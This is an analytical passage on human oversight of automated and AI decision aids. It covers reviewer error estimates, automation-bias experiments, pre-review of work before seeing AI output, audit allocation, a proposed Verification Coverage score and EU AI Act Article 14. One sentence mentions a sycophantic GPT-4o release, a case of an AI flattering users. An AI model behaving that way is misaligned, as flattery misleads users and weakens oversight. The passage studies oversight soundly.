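### Two independent reviewers

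Two people can also check the same work separately. Suppose that the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, so the second seems to find about half of all errors. If 30 is half, the total is 60:

total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20) out of an estimated 60, so they missed about 10. Allowing only for chance, the total could be between about 50 and 70. Biologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

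The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. Suppose the document contains another 40 errors that neither reviewer can see, perhaps because both lack the contract the document refers to. The two lists and the estimate of 60 stay the same, but there are 100 errors, and the reviewers missed 50 of them, not the estimated 10.

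The formula can also underestimate the number of errors when some are hard to find but not invisible. Suppose there are 40 easy errors that each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding, and 60 hard ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer finds about 42 errors, and about 33 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 53 or 54, which suggests that the reviewers missed two or three errors, when they actually missed about 49. Close agreement between reviewers can therefore mean that they are thorough, or that both find mostly the easy errors.

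Briand and colleagues (2000) compared estimates of this kind with the actual number of defects in software inspections. With too few inspectors, none of the statistical models was accurate enough, and they could substantially underestimate the number of defects. Models that allow for some defects being harder to find than others did better, but they need more inspectors, which multiplies the cost.

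Reviewers who start from the same AI review, as the developers in Tufano's experiment did, are not independent. Two copies of one language model are an even worse choice.

Different specialisms cause the opposite error. If one reviewer looks only at figures and the other only at citations, their lists hardly overlap and the formula gives a total that is much too high. The lists are still useful because they show what each reviewer overlooks. In an IRS pilot, examiners who specialised in wealthy taxpayers and examiners who normally carried out the random audits separately reviewed returns with more than $30 million of income. GAO reports that the two groups generally identified different issues. If the regular examiners never find the issues that the specialists find, those issues are also missing from the adjusted estimates of the tax gap.

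### Showing people an aid's failures

Bahner and colleagues (2008) let some trainees see an automated aid fail, whereas people usually learn to use one by watching it work. Participants looked after a simulated life-support system. When something broke, the aid offered a diagnosis, which they could check against other readings. According to the summary by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, participants who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper verification. In the two studies, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

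A warning seems to have much less effect than such an experience. Manzey and colleagues told 42 engineering students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they must check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of 14 students who worked without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

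Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake, much like the airline pilots who looked at a mode label and did nothing. A log of opened readings would have recorded a complete check, which is an objection to any remedy that makes reviewers tick a box for each step. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid affected people more than a period when it worked well did. Parasuraman's participants likewise did better when the monitor's reliability varied.

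Training for uncovered errors would have to be different, because these errors produce no diagnosis to verify. A more relevant demonstration would run a spelling checker on a letter full of wrong dates and show the trainee that it flags none of them. None of these experiments tested such a demonstration. Training could also go too far, because people who conclude that an aid is poor may start to ignore its correct alerts.

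### Accountability and training

Results conflict on whether accountability reduces errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students that they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not accountable. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots in a simulator, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

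Training has a similarly uneven record. Explaining over-reliance to Skitka's crews helped them resist wrong directions but not catch unsignalled events.

The studies may conflict on accountability because pilots already answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction adds little, whereas a student in a laboratory normally answers to no one. If so, accountability would help most where reviewers feel that nobody will look at their work again. The studies differed in too many ways to settle this.

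An employer can hold reviewers accountable only for misses that someone finds. Without random audits or planted errors, most of those will be covered errors, because missing one leaves a record of an ignored alert. Reviewers would then have good reason to handle every alert carefully and spend less time on everything else, so accountability based on the checks' records could increase the uncovered miss rate.

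### Reviewing before seeing the aid's output

A reviewer who inspects the work before seeing the aid's output can't yet take the absence of a flag as a sign that the work is correct. Radiologists in the MASAI trial read mammograms in this order, and Tufano and colleagues recommended it for code. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Surprisingly, they didn't take longer to complete the task.

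So the provisional answer protects people from the AI's mistakes but also reduces how much they benefit from its help. The AI gives no help with errors it doesn't look for, so looking independently first should be a clear gain for those errors. This is an inference, because the study did not measure findings outside the tool's scope.

Reviewers can't always look at the work before seeing the aid's findings. A spelling checker underlines words as the writer types them, and programmers usually run the tests before anyone reviews the code. Reviewers may also rush the first look if they know the aid's findings will follow. And, as with mammograms, looking first does not help a reader who has come to treat faint signs as harmless unless the software marks them.

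### Spending review time where no check looks

The simplest remedy is to move reviewers' time from checked items to unchecked ones. Suppose 5,000 items have passed a check and 1% of them are wrong, while another 5,000 have not been checked and 6% of them are wrong. A reviewer has time to read 1,000 items and finds 70% of the errors in them. The reviewer would find about 25 errors by splitting the time equally between the two groups, and 42 by reading only unchecked items.

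Errors in unchecked items may be harder to find, but the reviewer's time is still better spent on those items than on checked ones unless the reviewer would find fewer than about 12% of the unchecked errors. If some errors are more serious than others, the reviewer should compare how much expected harm an hour of review prevents in each group.

Reading none of the checked items is risky because nobody would notice if the check stopped working. Spending 100 of the 1,000 readings on a random sample of checked items lowers the expected number of errors found from 42 to about 38. But if the check failed and the error rate among those items rose to 6%, the reviewer would expect to find four errors in the sample instead of one. A pass is also weaker evidence than a rejection, as with the one-sided rewards used in training.

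The IRS now divides its research audits in a similar way. For 2021, it chose 1,500 returns by a method that gave every return some chance of selection, and another 2,500 that its AI models predicted would need large corrections. The second group directs examiners to likely errors, while the first still lets the IRS find errors the models miss. According to GAO, the old sample included more than 2,500 returns that claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers, but the new one includes fewer than 500 a year, so the IRS knows less about errors in that credit.

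Reviewers can follow this strategy only if they know which items a check has tested. Readers of headlines could see this from the "TRUE" stamps. Producers may also adapt. If Ecuador's tax authority had assigned its inspectors to check costs, the firms might have looked for another line on their tax returns to adjust.

### A proposal to report Verification Coverage

An outsider usually can't tell which errors an organisation looks for. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose that AI developers report what they call Verification Coverage next to a model's capability scores. It applies to one use of a model, such as screening job applicants, and asks six questions:

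| Component | Question |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Does real use stay within the purpose someone authorised? |
| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs? |
| Monitoring | Would anyone detect failures after release? |
| Accountability | Is a named party responsible? |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? |
| Revocation | Are there set conditions for withdrawing the system? |

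Each answer is yes (1) or no (0), and the lowest one counts, so a single zero blocks the use until someone fixes the gap. This prevents a company from making up for a missing test with good results elsewhere, which is roughly what happened when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It can also expose gaps. Konrad and colleagues cite a review which found that only 62 of 692 documents on AI medical devices approved in the US (9%) included a prospective study of how the device performs after release.

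But the proposal's six yes-or-no answers don't measure coverage in the sense of the share of errors that the checks can signal. A developer whose tests cover 5% of the likely errors could give the same "yes" as one whose tests cover 95%. The answers also don't show how many errors reviewers miss. A company could fill these gaps by also reporting the share of its outputs or rules that some check tests, and the error rate in its latest random audit of the rest. The error rate would cost much more to produce than the six answers, and companies would have an incentive to audit leniently.

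The rule may also be too strict to use. Konrad and colleagues rate the existing rules for medicine, credit, hiring, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each component, and all five fields have at least one "low". If a low rating counted as a zero, no system that merely met the existing standards in these fields could pass. The ratings describe laws and customary practice, so a particular hospital or bank could do better than its field. Konrad and colleagues respond to the charge of false precision by requiring anyone who publishes a summary score to show all six answers beside it.

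### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and education. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

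The experiments give little reason to expect awareness alone to help much, since Skitka's and Manzey's students had been told that their aids could fail and many still relied on them. A provider could comply with this part of Article 14 by adding a paragraph on automation bias to its manual, and the text sets no miss rate to show whether the paragraph worked.

The requirement to understand a system's limitations is more promising for errors that no check covers. If providers had to list the kinds of error their systems don't look for, overseers would know where to spend their time, as Thackray and Touchstone's students did when they caught every altitude malfunction that their aid ignored. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a list, though regulators could ask for one in guidance. Providers may object that the list can never be complete and that a court could later hold an omission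 against them.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, except where EU or national law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. This doubles the human work on each match and would catch some false matches. It can't catch cases where the system should have matched a person but didn't, because the reviewers never see them.
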